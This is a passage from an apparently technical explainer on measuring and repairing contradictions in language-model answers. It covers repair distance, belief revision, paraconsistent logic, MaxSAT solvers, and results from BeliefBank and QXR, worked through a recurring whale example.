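Each of the six conflicts is between a correct answer and a wrong one. Two correct answers, *mammal* and *lungs*, conflict with three wrong ones, so changing the correct answers resolves the conflicts in two changes instead of three.

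Preferring the smallest repair makes sense if mistakes are independent and equally likely. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that before seeing the answers we thought the whale was equally likely to be a fish or a mammal. The model's answers contain two mistakes if the whale is a fish and three if it is a mammal. The third mistake multiplies the probability by 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the whale is four times as likely to be a fish. This reasoning fails when several mistakes have the same cause, such as a general impression of what sea animals are like. The reasoning also ignores the model's confidences, which are much lower for the three wrong answers and could be used to weight the changes.

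Picking the answer that is in the most conflicts leads to the same mistake, because *mammal* and *lungs* are each in three conflicts and the wrong answers are in two each. Hunter and Konieczny propose dividing the blame by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to the number of minimal conflicts, it splits the blame for each conflict equally among the answers in it. The correct answers *mammal* and *lungs* still get the most blame, at 1.5 units each, while the three wrong answers get 1 each and *animal*, which is in no conflict, gets 0.

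### Repair as belief revision

The smallest repair is also an example of a well-known method of belief revision, which Mukesh Dalal proposed in 1988. It applies when a reasoner learns something that contradicts its beliefs. The reasoner considers every assignment of truth values that the new information allows and keeps those closest to its old beliefs. The method measures closeness by Hamming distance, which *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) defines as the number of statements on which two assignments differ.

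To apply Dalal's method to the whale, we treat the six answers as the old beliefs and the nine rules as the new information. The rules allow 13 assignments. The fish is the closest to the six answers, at distance 2, and three others, including the zoologist's answers, are at distance 3. The method therefore returns the fish, and the repair distance is 2.

According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), Dalal's method satisfies all eight postulates of the AGM model of belief revision. The postulates govern how a reasoner fits new information into old beliefs, so a reasoner can follow them all and still end up with false beliefs.

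They also don't determine how much of the old beliefs to keep. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) compares Dalal's method with "drastic" revision, which discards every old belief if the new information contradicts any of them. For the whale, drastic revision would leave all 13 assignments possible, so we could no longer say whether a whale is an animal.

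### When several repairs are possible

Suppose the model had correctly answered that a whale breathes air. Four conflicts would remain, and two repairs would tie for the smallest, with two changes each. Reversing *mammal* and *lungs* gives an air-breathing fish, which the nine rules allow. Reversing *fish* and *gills* gives the zoologist's answers. The tie doesn't affect the score, since both repairs give a repair distance of 2. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the repaired answers, because the rules provide no basis for choosing between them.

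One option is to report all the repairs. Another is to trust only what holds in every repair, which database researchers call consistent query answering. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Laouar describe three standards of this kind in *Preliminary Report on Scalable Optimal-Repair Based Query Answering with Non-Binary Conflicts*. They define a repair as what remains after deletions, provided that nothing deleted could be restored without causing a contradiction. A repair need not involve the fewest deletions. The original whale answers have two such repairs: {mammal, lungs, animal} and {fish, gills, not breathing air, animal}.

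The three standards give different results if we suppose that nobody asked the model about *animal*:

| Accept a statement if it follows from | mammal | fish | animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one repair | yes | yes | yes |
| every repair | no | no | yes |
| the answers that all repairs share | no | no | no |

Mammals and fish are both animals, so *animal* follows from either repair, even though the two repairs now share no answers. The first standard accepts statements that contradict each other, so we can't safely combine the statements it accepts.

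Keeping only the answers that survive every repair is cautious, but it discards five of the whale model's six original answers, leaving only *animal*. An answer that survives every repair may still be false, because a false answer that conflicts with nothing also survives. If there is some reason to trust one fact over another, ranking the facts can rule out some repairs.

The number of repairs can grow exponentially, but a SAT solver can search for one that fails to support a statement without listing them all. Bienvenu and colleagues tested this on 523,000 facts about restaurant inspections, which contained 219,000 conflicts. Their largest query had almost 32,000 possible answers, and their fastest method took 82 seconds to find those that hold in every preferred repair. That method works only when each conflict is between two facts, as all of them were in this dataset. A method for conflicts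 of any size failed to finish within 15 minutes, but a hybrid that treated pairs separately took 133 seconds.

### Leaving the contradiction in place

It is also possible to reason from an inconsistent set of answers without repairing it. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the whale model's answers imply that whales can fly. Paraconsistent logics restrict the rules of inference so that a contradiction does not imply every statement.

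Hunter and Konieczny describe a logic with three truth values: true, false and both. "Both" is acceptable wherever "true" or "false" would be, so a rule like those in the whale example holds whenever it mentions a statement with the value "both". The logic uses this value as sparingly as possible. In the whale example, only *lungs* and either *mammal* or *fish* need it. *Animal* remains simply true, and nothing follows about flying.

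The number of statements that need the value "both" also measures inconsistency. Hunter and Konieczny divide it by the total number of statements, which gives 2/6 for the whale. Unlike repair distance, this measure depends on how the rules are written. If we list only the six whale rules that imply the rest, giving the value "both" to *lungs* alone is enough.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a paraconsistent reasoning program that consults a language model about individual statements. The program asks separately whether the model can verify each statement and whether it can refute it.

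| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | contradictory | true |
| **Cannot verify** | false | unknown |

For example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the date is right for European exploration but the claim leaves out earlier peoples. On questions from two factual benchmarks, this method raised macro-F1 by about 6 percentage points over asking for a single verdict. The program abstained when the result was contradictory or unknown, so some of the gain may come from skipping difficult cases.

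Allen and colleagues then applied the program to a medical knowledge base with 228 stated facts and 712 inferred ones. It found 92 contradictions that correspond to medically significant errors. The rules implied, for instance, that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The contradictions did not spread to the rest of the knowledge base, which was still usable.

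In a case like this, keeping the contradiction is safer than an automatic repair, which might select the dangerous answer and leave no sign of the conflict. But a user who needs a yes or no does not get one. The logic also supports fewer conclusions. When *lungs* has the value "both", for example, we can no longer infer that the whale breathes air.

### What a good measure should do

Logicians have proposed many measures of inconsistency and judge them by postulates, which are properties that a sensible measure should arguably have. Thimm (2016), in *On the Compliance of Rationality Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, checked 15 measures against 18 postulates. Hunter and Konieczny had proposed the first five in 2006:

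- **Consistency.** The measure is 0 for consistent sets and only for those.
- **Normalization.** It lies between 0 and 1.
- **Monotony.** Adding a claim never lowers it.
- **Free-formula independence.** Removing a claim that is in no minimal conflict doesn't change it.
- **Dominance.** Replacing a claim with a weaker one never raises it.

Researchers generally accept only the first. In *Revisiting Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, for example, Besnard objects to some of the others and proposes a new series.

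Meeting many postulates does not make a measure useful. The simplest measure, which is 1 for every inconsistent set and 0 for every consistent one, met 12 of the 18 postulates, and no other measure met more. A satisfiability score gives the same information about a single set. Thimm's *On the Expressivity of Inconsistency Measures* therefore also compares how many different values each measure can take. For sets of up to six claims, the yes/no measure can take two values, the smallest number of claims to give up can take seven, and the number of minimal conflicts can take 21.

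Most of these measures treat rules and claims the same way, so a repair could discard a rule. Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, define versions that assume the constraints are correct. One of these is repair distance, the smallest number of database entries needed to include at least one from every minimal conflict.

The next table applies some of the properties from this literature to the three scores, each for a single set of answers. In the table, the violation rate and the yes/no verdict measure inconsistency, so a higher value is worse.

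| Property | Violation rate | Satisfiable or not | Repair distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero only for satisfiable sets | only if every statement has an answer | yes | yes |
| Same for equivalent lists of rules | no | yes | yes |
| Never falls when rules become stricter | no | yes | yes |
| Never falls when the model answers more questions | no | yes | yes |
| Changing some single answer always lowers it | no | no | yes |
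| No single change has an outsized effect | no | no | yes |
| Never above 1 | yes | yes | no |

Adding rules can lower the violation rate, as it did for the model that denied that a poodle is a dog. Adding answers can lower it too, because more rules then apply and the model may satisfy them. Parisi and Grant point out that this is why monotony, the requirement that additions never lower a measure of inconsistency, does not suit a ratio. Dividing repair distance by the number of answers would keep it below 1, but it would no longer satisfy monotony.

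The fifth row matters to anyone who corrects answers one at a time. Suppose a model says that Rex is a dog, a *Canis familiaris*, a cat and a *Felis catus*. Four rules together make each Latin name equivalent to its English name, and a fifth is *dog → not cat*. The model breaks one of five applicable rules, so its violation rate is 0.20. Changing *dog* to "false" is one of the two changes needed to repair the answers, but it raises the rate to 0.33, because the model still accepts *Canis familiaris* and so breaks one of the three rules that still apply. Changing any one of the other answers also raises the rate. The repair distance falls from 2 to 1 when *dog* changes.

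Repair distance has weaknesses of its own. It does not always satisfy a postulate called penalty, under which removing any claim in a minimal conflict should lower the measure. For example, if we withdraw only *fish* from the whale answers, the distance is still 2.

The repair distance also ignores the size of a conflict. Hunter and Konieczny discuss a lottery in which one ticket will win, and a person who believes of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, and the repair distance is 1 however many tickets there are. The beliefs are plainly at odds when there are two tickets, but when there are a million, each belief is almost certainly correct and giving one up at random would be unreasonable.

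A measure by Kevin Knight reflects this difference. It is 1 minus the highest probability that every belief can meet or exceed at the same time. If we take it as certain that exactly one of *n* tickets will win, every belief "this ticket will lose" can have a probability of (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the inconsistency is 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two tickets and 0.000001 for a million. The answers about the whale also score 0.5, because two conflicting answers cannot both have a probability above one half, and splitting the probability evenly between the fish and the mammal gives every answer at least that much.

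Thimm shows that no measure can both give every minimal conflict a value of 1, as repair distance does, and let the value shrink towards 0 as conflicts grow. A long list of answers that are each 99% likely to be correct may well contain a mistake, so a small positive repair distance is not always a sign of poor reasoning.

### How hard the smallest repair is to find

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard even when every conflict involves only two answers. A special case is the puzzle of posting the fewest guards at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one end or both. For each junction we write a statement to which the model answers "true", and for each road we add a rule that the statements for its two ends cannot both be true. Each road then gives a minimal conflict, and the smallest repair has as many changes as the puzzle needs guards. When conflicts can involve more than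 two answers, their number can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so even listing them may take too long.

A quick approximation is to remove the answer that appears in the most conflicts and repeat until no conflict is left. If there are *m* conflicts, this greedy method removes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many answers as necessary. For the whale, it removes *mammal* and then *lungs*, and removing fewer answers would leave a conflict.

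*Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* proposes another approximation that allows fractional deletions. Each fact gets a number between 0 and 1, the numbers in every conflict must add up to at least 1, and the measure is the smallest possible total. In the table of five airports, giving every row 0.5 yields 2.5, compared with the 3 deletions needed. A computer can find this total quickly, and the measure keeps the main advantages of repair distance: it is positive for every inconsistent set, it never falls when rules become stricter, some deletion always lowers it while conflicts remain, and no single deletion lowers it by an outsized amount.

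Exact repair is manageable when conflicts are few and local. If two groups of answers have no conflicts between them, we can repair each group separately and add the distances. With 1,000 answers in 200 separate groups of five, a program has to try at most 6,400 combinations (200 × 2⁵) instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

He and colleagues prove a more general result for groups that overlap a little. They link any two claims that occur in the same minimal conflict, then arrange the claims in overlapping groups, called bags, so that every linked pair shares a bag. The bags form a tree in which all the bags that contain a given claim are connected. The treewidth, *t*, is the size of the largest bag minus 1, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest.

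The whale answers fit into three bags:

- mammal, lungs, fish
- mammal, lungs, gills
- mammal, lungs, breathes air

The treewidth is 2, since each bag has three members. A program can go through the bags in turn, trying all 2³ = 8 ways to keep or remove the answers in each and storing the fewest removals needed for each choice about *mammal* and *lungs*. In general, the work grows as 2 to the power *t* + 1, multiplied by a factor that grows only moderately with the numbers of claims and conflicts. The method requires a list of the minimal conflicts and a suitable arrangement of bags as input.

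### A language model as the judge

All these methods assume that we know the rules. QXR, a system by He and colleagues, works on ordinary sentences and uses a language model to check whether a group of claims is consistent. When the model classifies the group as inconsistent, QXR uses QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, to search for a minimal conflict.

Suppose that claims 3 and 7 in a list of eight contradict each other. The search proceeds as follows:

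1. Claims 5–8 are consistent, but all eight together are not, so at least one of claims 1–4 is part of the conflict.
2. Claims 3–8 are inconsistent, so the search can ignore claims 1 and 2.
3. Claims 4–8 are consistent, so claim 3 is necessary for the conflict.
4. Keeping claim 3, the search divides claims 5–8 in the same way. Claims 3, 7 and 8 are inconsistent, so it can ignore 5 and 6.
5. Claims 3 and 8 are consistent but claims 3 and 7 are not, so the conflict is {3, 7}.

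The number of questions needed to find a conflict of *k* claims among *N* grows roughly as *k* log *N*. Checking every pair among 30 claims would take 435 questions. Any method guaranteed to find one conflicting pair among them needs at least nine yes/no questions, because eight questions have only 256 possible sequences of answers. A single wrong reply from the judge can send the search into the wrong half of the list.

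After finding a conflict, QXR removes one of the claims involved and rechecks the rest, repeating this until the judge labels them consistent. The design uses a greedy hitting set to choose what to remove. But in the experiments QXR treated all the claims as one group and found one conflict per round, so every claim in the conflict was an equally good choice and a fixed rule picked which one to remove.

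He and colleagues compared QXR with a direct method, in which the same model reads all the claims and returns the largest consistent subset in one step. They tested both on two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC test set contains 24 to 32 claims based on Wikipedia edits, with two to six planted contradictions. The FEVER test sets combine supported claims with refuted claims and the evidence against them. Precision is the share of kept claims that belong in a correct smallest repair, and recall is the share of claims in that repair that the method kept. When several smallest repairs were possible, the researchers scored the output against the one it matched best.

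| Judge | VitaminC recall, direct | VitaminC recall, QXR | FEVER F1, direct | FEVER F1, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 | 0.990 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

On VitaminC, QXR had higher recall and F1 than the direct method with all seven models in the study. The researchers attribute the direct method's low recall to over-pruning, meaning that a model discards many unrelated claims once it detects a contradiction. On FEVER, QXR was better with every model except Opus 4.6.

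A VitaminC set has about 28 claims on average, and the smallest repair removes about four. A method that kept every claim would therefore have a precision of about 0.86, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven models scored below this F1 with the direct method. QXR scored between 0.960 and 0.981, which is better than keeping every claim, but by a smaller margin than it beat the direct method on those six models.

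Over-pruning doesn't fully explain the result for Opus 4.6. With the direct method, its precision on VitaminC was only 0.654, whereas discarding claims at random would leave precision at about 0.86. The direct method required the model to copy out the full text of every claim it kept, so formatting errors may have caused some of the failures. If so, the rise in recall from 0.574 to 0.968 overstates how much QXR helps the model reason.

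The fixed rule for choosing which claim to remove may be one reason QXR did worse with Opus 4.6 on FEVER. In FEVER, one false claim can contradict several pieces of evidence. Removing the false claim resolves all the conflicts at once, but a rule that happens to pick the evidence removes one true sentence after another. VitaminC's conflicts do not overlap, so removing either claim in a pair works equally well.

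He and colleagues also tried other prompts for the direct method, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, on part of the VitaminC data. None helped consistently. But with the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an F1 of 0.806 on this part and 0.912 on the full data, so the choice of test sets alone can make a large difference. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, an earlier version of the paper, includes an artificial dataset on which the direct method had the opposite problem, keeping 99.3% of the good claims but with a precision of only 0.515, compared with 0.664 for QXR.

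The third test used RAMDocs, a collection of questions with conflicting search results. Each set had 30 text snippets and ten known conflicts. QXR raised F1 for four of five models, for example from 0.724 to 0.863 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5 it lowered F1 slightly, from 0.882 to 0.870, because precision fell from 0.962 to 0.887. With Qwen2.5 32B, QXR had a recall of 0.998 but a precision of 0.854. A judge that misses many conflicts would produce this pattern, because QXR would then remove very little.

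Every planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a perfect judge of pairs could find them all. The dataset therefore doesn't test whether QXR can find contradictions that appear only when three or more claims are considered together, which was the main theoretical reason for looking beyond pairs. He and colleagues also warn that automatic removal can suppress a correct minority view.

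The claims in all three tests come from written sources, so the results show how well a model can repair other people's contradictions, not how consistent its own answers are. A researcher could run QXR on a model's own answers and count the removals to estimate the model's repair distance. False alarms and unnecessary removals would raise the estimate, and missed conflicts would lower it. If the model judged its own answers, a misconception that led it to contradict itself could also keep it from noticing the contradiction.

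## Weighing answers against constraints: BeliefBank

The smallest repair classified the whale as a fish because it penalized every change equally. But the model was much more confident that a whale is a mammal (0.95) than that it is a fish (0.60), and a repair can penalize changes to confident answers more heavily. *BeliefBank*, the 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues, corrected a language model's answers this way.

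### Weighted MaxSAT

Finding the repair with the lowest penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem, a version of the satisfiability problem with hard clauses, which must be satisfied, and soft clauses, which each carry a penalty if broken. The solver looks for truth values that satisfy every hard clause and minimize the total penalty. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three statements, A, B and C. The hard clauses require at least one of A and B, and require C if B is true. The soft clauses are "not A", with a penalty of 1, and "not C", with a penalty of 3. Making only A true gives a penalty of 1. Making B true instead forces C to be true and gives a penalty of 3, so the first option is better.

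To repair a model's answers, we enter each answer as a soft clause whose penalty is the model's confidence. Three of the clauses for the whale are:

| Source | Clause | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on *mammal* | mammal | 0.95 |
| Answer on *breathes air* | not breathes air | 0.60 |
| Rule 6 | not mammal, or lungs | hard |

If all nine rules are hard, 13 assignments remain possible, and the cheapest one makes the whale a mammal.

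| The whale becomes | Answers reversed | Changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mammal | *fish*, *gills*, *breathes air* | 3 | 1.75 |
| a fish | *mammal*, *lungs* | 2 | 1.85 |
| neither, but with gills | *mammal*, *fish*, *lungs* | 3 | 2.45 |

The weights narrowly reverse the result of the plain count. If the model's confidence in *gills* had been 0.66 instead of 0.55, the weighted result would also have favored the fish.

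A solver can prove that 1.75 is the minimum without comparing all 13 assignments. It can start from a conflict, such as the one between *mammal* and *fish*. Every repair must change one of the two, which adds a penalty of at least 0.60. The solver records this amount and subtracts it from both penalties, leaving 0.35 for *mammal* and nothing for *fish*. It then looks for another conflict between answers that still have a penalty.

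| Conflict | Amount recorded | Penalty left over |
|---|---|---|
| mammal, fish | 0.60 | mammal 0.35 |
| mammal, not breathing air | 0.35 | not breathing air 0.25 |
| lungs, not breathing air | 0.25 | lungs 0.65 |
| gills, lungs | 0.55 | lungs 0.10 |

The recorded amounts add up to 1.75. The subtraction ensures that no part of a penalty counts twice, so every repair has a total penalty of at least 1.75. The mammal repair has a penalty of exactly 1.75, so no repair can have a lower one. Sometimes the recorded amounts add up to less than the true minimum, and solvers that work this way then add more clauses and continue the search.

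### Confidence as a price

The choice between the mammal and the fish is close partly because raw confidences make poor penalties for changing answers. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", its confidence in the chosen answer lies between 0.5 and 1. The penalty for changing one answer can therefore never exceed the penalty for changing two others, even if the model is certain of the one and unsure of the two. Changing an answer with a confidence of 0.5 still carries a penalty of 0.5, although the model has no preference.

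Probability theory suggests a different penalty for reversing an answer held with confidence *p*: the log odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If each *p* is the probability that the answer is right, and errors are independent, the most probable satisfiable set is the one with the smallest sum of log odds over the reversed answers.

| Confidence | Price as raw confidence | Price as log odds |
|---|---|---|
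| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

With these penalties, the mammal has a total penalty of 1.01 and the fish 5.14, which makes the mammal about 62 times as probable. A model's confidences are seldom accurate probabilities, and its errors often have a common cause, so the factor of 62 is not reliable. But the comparison shows how much of the information in the confidences *BeliefBank* loses by using them raw.

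### When the rules are soft too

*BeliefBank* treats its rules as soft and gives each one a penalty. The solver can leave a contradiction in place if removing it would incur too large a penalty. Suppose every whale rule has the same penalty, *w*.

| Answers reversed | Rules still broken | Cost | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 5*w* | **1.00** | 2.00 | 4.00 |
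| *fish*, *gills* | 9 | 1.15 + *w* | 1.35 | **1.55** | 1.95 |
| *fish*, *gills*, *breathes air* | none | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | **1.75** |
| *mammal*, *lungs* | none | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Bold marks the option with the lowest total penalty in each column. The number of answers the solver changes depends on *w*. It changes none when 5*w* is less than 1.15 + *w*, or *w* is below 0.2875. Between 0.2875 and 0.6, it reverses *fish* and *gills* but keeps the answer that whales do not breathe air, because breaking rule 9 adds a smaller penalty than changing that answer. Above 0.6, it reverses all three.

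Unlike repair distance, the soft version depends on how the experimenter writes the rules. Listing an exclusion twice doubles its penalty, and adding a derived rule penalises the same conflict again.

| List of rules | No change below | *Fish* and *gills* change | All three change above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rules | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each exclusion listed once | 0.575 | 0.575 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
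| Nine rules and the three derived ones | 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.30 |

At *w* = 0.4, the solver changes two answers under the first of these logically equivalent lists, none under the second and three under the third. A count of changed answers from a soft system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalties and the exact list of rules.

### How BeliefBank works

Kassner and colleagues started with 121 general concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog". They collected facts about them from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and rewrote the facts as implications, so "dogs have tails" became "if X is a dog, X has a tail". They then removed incorrect rules by hand. For the exclusions they also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and assumed that neighbouring categories at the same level exclude each other. This gave the 2,612 rules, to which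 they added the weaker backward rules.

The statements concern 85 animals and plants. For each one, annotators labelled only the statements that no other statement implied, and the rules supplied the remaining labels. Kassner and colleagues call the 12,525 resulting labels "silver" rather than "gold" because the rules have exceptions.

The language model was a version of Macaw based on T5-large, which Google released in 2019. Macaw's developers had trained it on about 400,000 questions and answers, and the researchers did not retrain it. They asked the questions in ten batches. After each batch, the solver Z3 checked all the model's answers so far and reversed those that clashed too strongly with others. Every rule concerns a single animal or plant, so the task splits into 85 separate problems of about 147 statements each, which helps keep it manageable.

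The balance between answers and rules matters here as it did for the whale. The system adjusts it by multiplying the model's confidences by a factor λ (lambda), which has the same effect as dividing every rule's penalty by λ. *BeliefBank* uses two tuned penalties, but the draft it replaced, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), set a penalty for each rule individually. Three crowd workers judged whether each implication held always, usually, sometimes, rarely or never, and the draft converted their average rating into a penalty.

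*BeliefBank* has a second mechanism, feedback, which changes the question instead of the answer. The system adds three of its stored answers to each new question. For example, Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but "no" when the question began with the reminder that swallows are not fish. One version picks the stored answers at random from those about the same animal or plant. The other picks the most relevant ones, meaning those that would clash most strongly with a "yes" or a "no" to the new question.

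### Results

F1 and consistency (1 − τ) after the first, fifth and tenth batches, in per cent:

| System | F1, batch 1 | F1, batch 5 | F1, batch 10 | Consistency, batch 1 | Consistency, batch 5 | Consistency, batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Random feedback | 69.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
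| Solver | 72.3 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 72.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

The solver does not reach 100% consistency because its rules are soft. It sometimes leaves a rule broken, as it did with rule 9 for the whale at *w* = 0.4.

Feedback works better when the stored answers improve along the way. Kassner and colleagues also tried asking all the questions first and then repeating each one with relevant answers from the whole uncorrected set. This gave an F1 of only 74.5%, even though far more information was available for each question. Reminders about unrelated animals and plants made no significant difference.

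In a small further test, a person corrected the wrong answers (six on average) after the first batch, and the system then continued with the solver alone. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 percentage points higher than before, not counting the gain from the corrected answers.

### Why the answers became more accurate

Most of Macaw's mistakes were false statements that it accepted as true. Its recall was about 98%, so it accepted nearly every true statement, but its precision was about 54%, so nearly half of the statements it accepted were false. Some of the false ones were bizarre, such as "a poodle is a bathroom".

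Exclusions are well suited to removing such errors. If a model accepts that a poodle is both a dog and a plant, one answer must change. "A poodle is a dog" implies many other true statements, which the model almost always accepts too, so rejecting it would break many rules. A stray false "yes" usually has less support. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which the rules forbid. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

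If recall stayed at 98%, an F1 of 85.8% means that the solver cut the number of accepted false statements from about 83 to about 30 per 100 true ones. A simpler way to reduce the same bias is to accept a "yes" only when the model's confidence is high. Kassner and colleagues do not report how the solver compares with this method, so it is unclear how much of the 16.5-point gain required rules.

### Does consistency itself bring accuracy?

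Kassner and colleagues write that "improving consistency in this way improves accuracy". Their results suggest that the gain in accuracy depends mostly on how consistency is improved.

After the first batch, the solver had raised consistency from 73.2% to 98.2%, but F1 by only 3 points. By the tenth batch, consistency was slightly lower, at 96.0%, but the gain in F1 had grown to 16.5 points. The first gain in F1 was small because the solver had only about 15 answers for each animal or plant, so few rules connected them and it could achieve near-perfect consistency with few corrections. After ten batches, it had about 147 answers for each. By contrast, random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points without changing consistency.

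The solver also adds knowledge that the model's answers did not contain, because it uses rules that people collected and checked. A rule such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird" supplies a true fact about every dog in the data. With false rules, the same solver would have made the answers just as consistent but probably less accurate. The balance between rules and confidences was also tuned on labelled statements, but it consists of only a couple of numbers, which cannot determine which individual answers are right.

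A subtler problem is that most of the labels came from the rules, so they largely satisfy the rules by construction. If the list had contained the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", a penguin would have received the label "can fly", and a model that correctly answered that penguins can't fly would have lost points until the solver changed its answer. The measured accuracy is therefore partly agreement with the rules. The size of this effect depends on how many of the rules fail for these animals and plants, and nobody has reported that number.

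Later work separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. Mitchell and colleagues repaired the same set of Macaw answers twice, once with hand-made rules and once with constraints that a second model had estimated.

| Answers | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Repaired with hand-made rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Repaired with estimated constraints | 0.914 | 0.920 |

The hand-made rules gave the more consistent answers and the estimated constraints gave the more accurate ones. Macaw's raw F1 differed by almost 14 points between this study and *BeliefBank*, but after repair with hand-made rules (the middle row) it was 0.862 in one and 0.858 in the other. The gain was small in the study where Macaw had fewer errors to remove. A solver check also raised set consistency far more than accuracy on the case files of Salla and colleagues.

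Restoring consistency tends to improve accuracy when the rules are true and the correct answers have more confidence or support behind them than the wrong ones. Both conditions held for most of Macaw's mistakes.

### When the solver gets it wrong

The mechanism that corrected the answer about the pine also led BeliefBank to conclude that a rat is a cat, because many weak backward rules together outweighed a correct answer and the strong rule that supported it. To use invented numbers, if the correct answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the strong rule has a penalty of 1, eight weak rules with a penalty of 0.25 each outweigh them by 2.0 to 1.9.

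The solver adds up these penalties as if each rule were a separate piece of evidence. But many small mammals share most of a cat's listed properties, so the fifth such property adds little evidence beyond the first four. The number of rules also depends on how many facts about cats ConceptNet contains. Making the exclusions hard constraints would have prevented this error, but then the solver could never overrule a wrong exclusion, and the assumption behind the exclusions is only approximate.

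Feedback can also spread errors. The system stored the false answer "a poodle is not a mammal" and used it as a reminder, which led Macaw to change its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. Results with feedback therefore depend on the order of the questions.

An alternative is to let the model reconsider its answers instead of reversing them for it. *LogicVault*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, translates each response into logic, uses Z3 to check it against everything stored so far, and shows the model the minimal conflict if there is one. A separate part of the system, based on the AGM model of belief revision, handles cases where the world has changed. On a benchmark of 500 scenarios, *LogicVault* reduced contradictions between answers by 78% across six models. It also improved their accuracy on single questions from three existing logic tests.

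*BeliefBank* is limited to yes/no questions on topics for which somebody has written rules. It could not have handled an exchange that Kassner and colleagues mention, in which the model said that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. To find these contradictions, a program would have to turn free answers into statements and identify the relations between them without prewritten rules.

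### Certified repair

Users of repaired answers may want proof that the solver worked correctly. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry*, another paper from ICLR 2026, proposes a method that provides this proof. A language model gives candidate answers with preference scores, and the solver selects the set with the highest total preference that satisfies all the constraints. Because the constraints are hard, the method never leaves a known contradiction in the answers, unlike *BeliefBank*.

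The program also outputs certificates, which let others check the result without trusting the solver. The list of truth values is itself a certificate of feasibility, since anyone can check the clauses against it. Proving that no better set exists requires more evidence. For the whale, the four conflicts that add up to 1.75 are enough, and checking them requires only addition. Larger problems need long proofs, which the solver has to record as it works. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts explain in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* that such proofs are worthwhile because modern solvers are so complex that their code is prone to bugs.

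A certificate covers only the formulas the solver received. Orvalho and colleagues, who had language models write the formulas for scheduling and similar tasks, therefore checked every solution against a second set of formulas known to be correct. In one example, GPT-5.5 worked out a schedule directly and put two jobs in the wrong order. When it wrote a MaxSAT program for the same task, the solver found an optimal schedule. With some models, more than 80% of the solutions passed the check, but even a perfect solver returned some wrong schedules because the model had mistranslated the task. *Certified Coherent Reasoning* avoids this problem in its proposed benchmarks by using symbols, or simplified English that translates unambiguously into logic. Its abstract gives no experimental results.

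The paper also defines two scores. The coherence gap is the log-preference that the program must lose to make the answers satisfiable. The repair distance measures how much the answers change, as in belief revision. If the preferences are the model's probabilities, the gap is the sum of the log odds of the reversed answers. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders, as they do for the whale model and a zoologist who is 0.95 confident of every answer but wrongly denies that whales breathe air.

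| Answers | Fewest changes | Coherence gap |
|---|---|---|
| The whale model's | 2 | 1.01 |
| The zoologist's, with one confident slip | 1 | 2.94 |

More of the whale model's answers need to change, but it has little confidence in the wrong ones. The two scores also favour different repairs, because the repair with the fewest changes makes the whale a fish and the one with the smallest gap makes it a mammal. If the model were equally confident in every answer, both scores would favour the fish. This is the special case in which the method coincides with Dalal's.

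### Repairing probabilities

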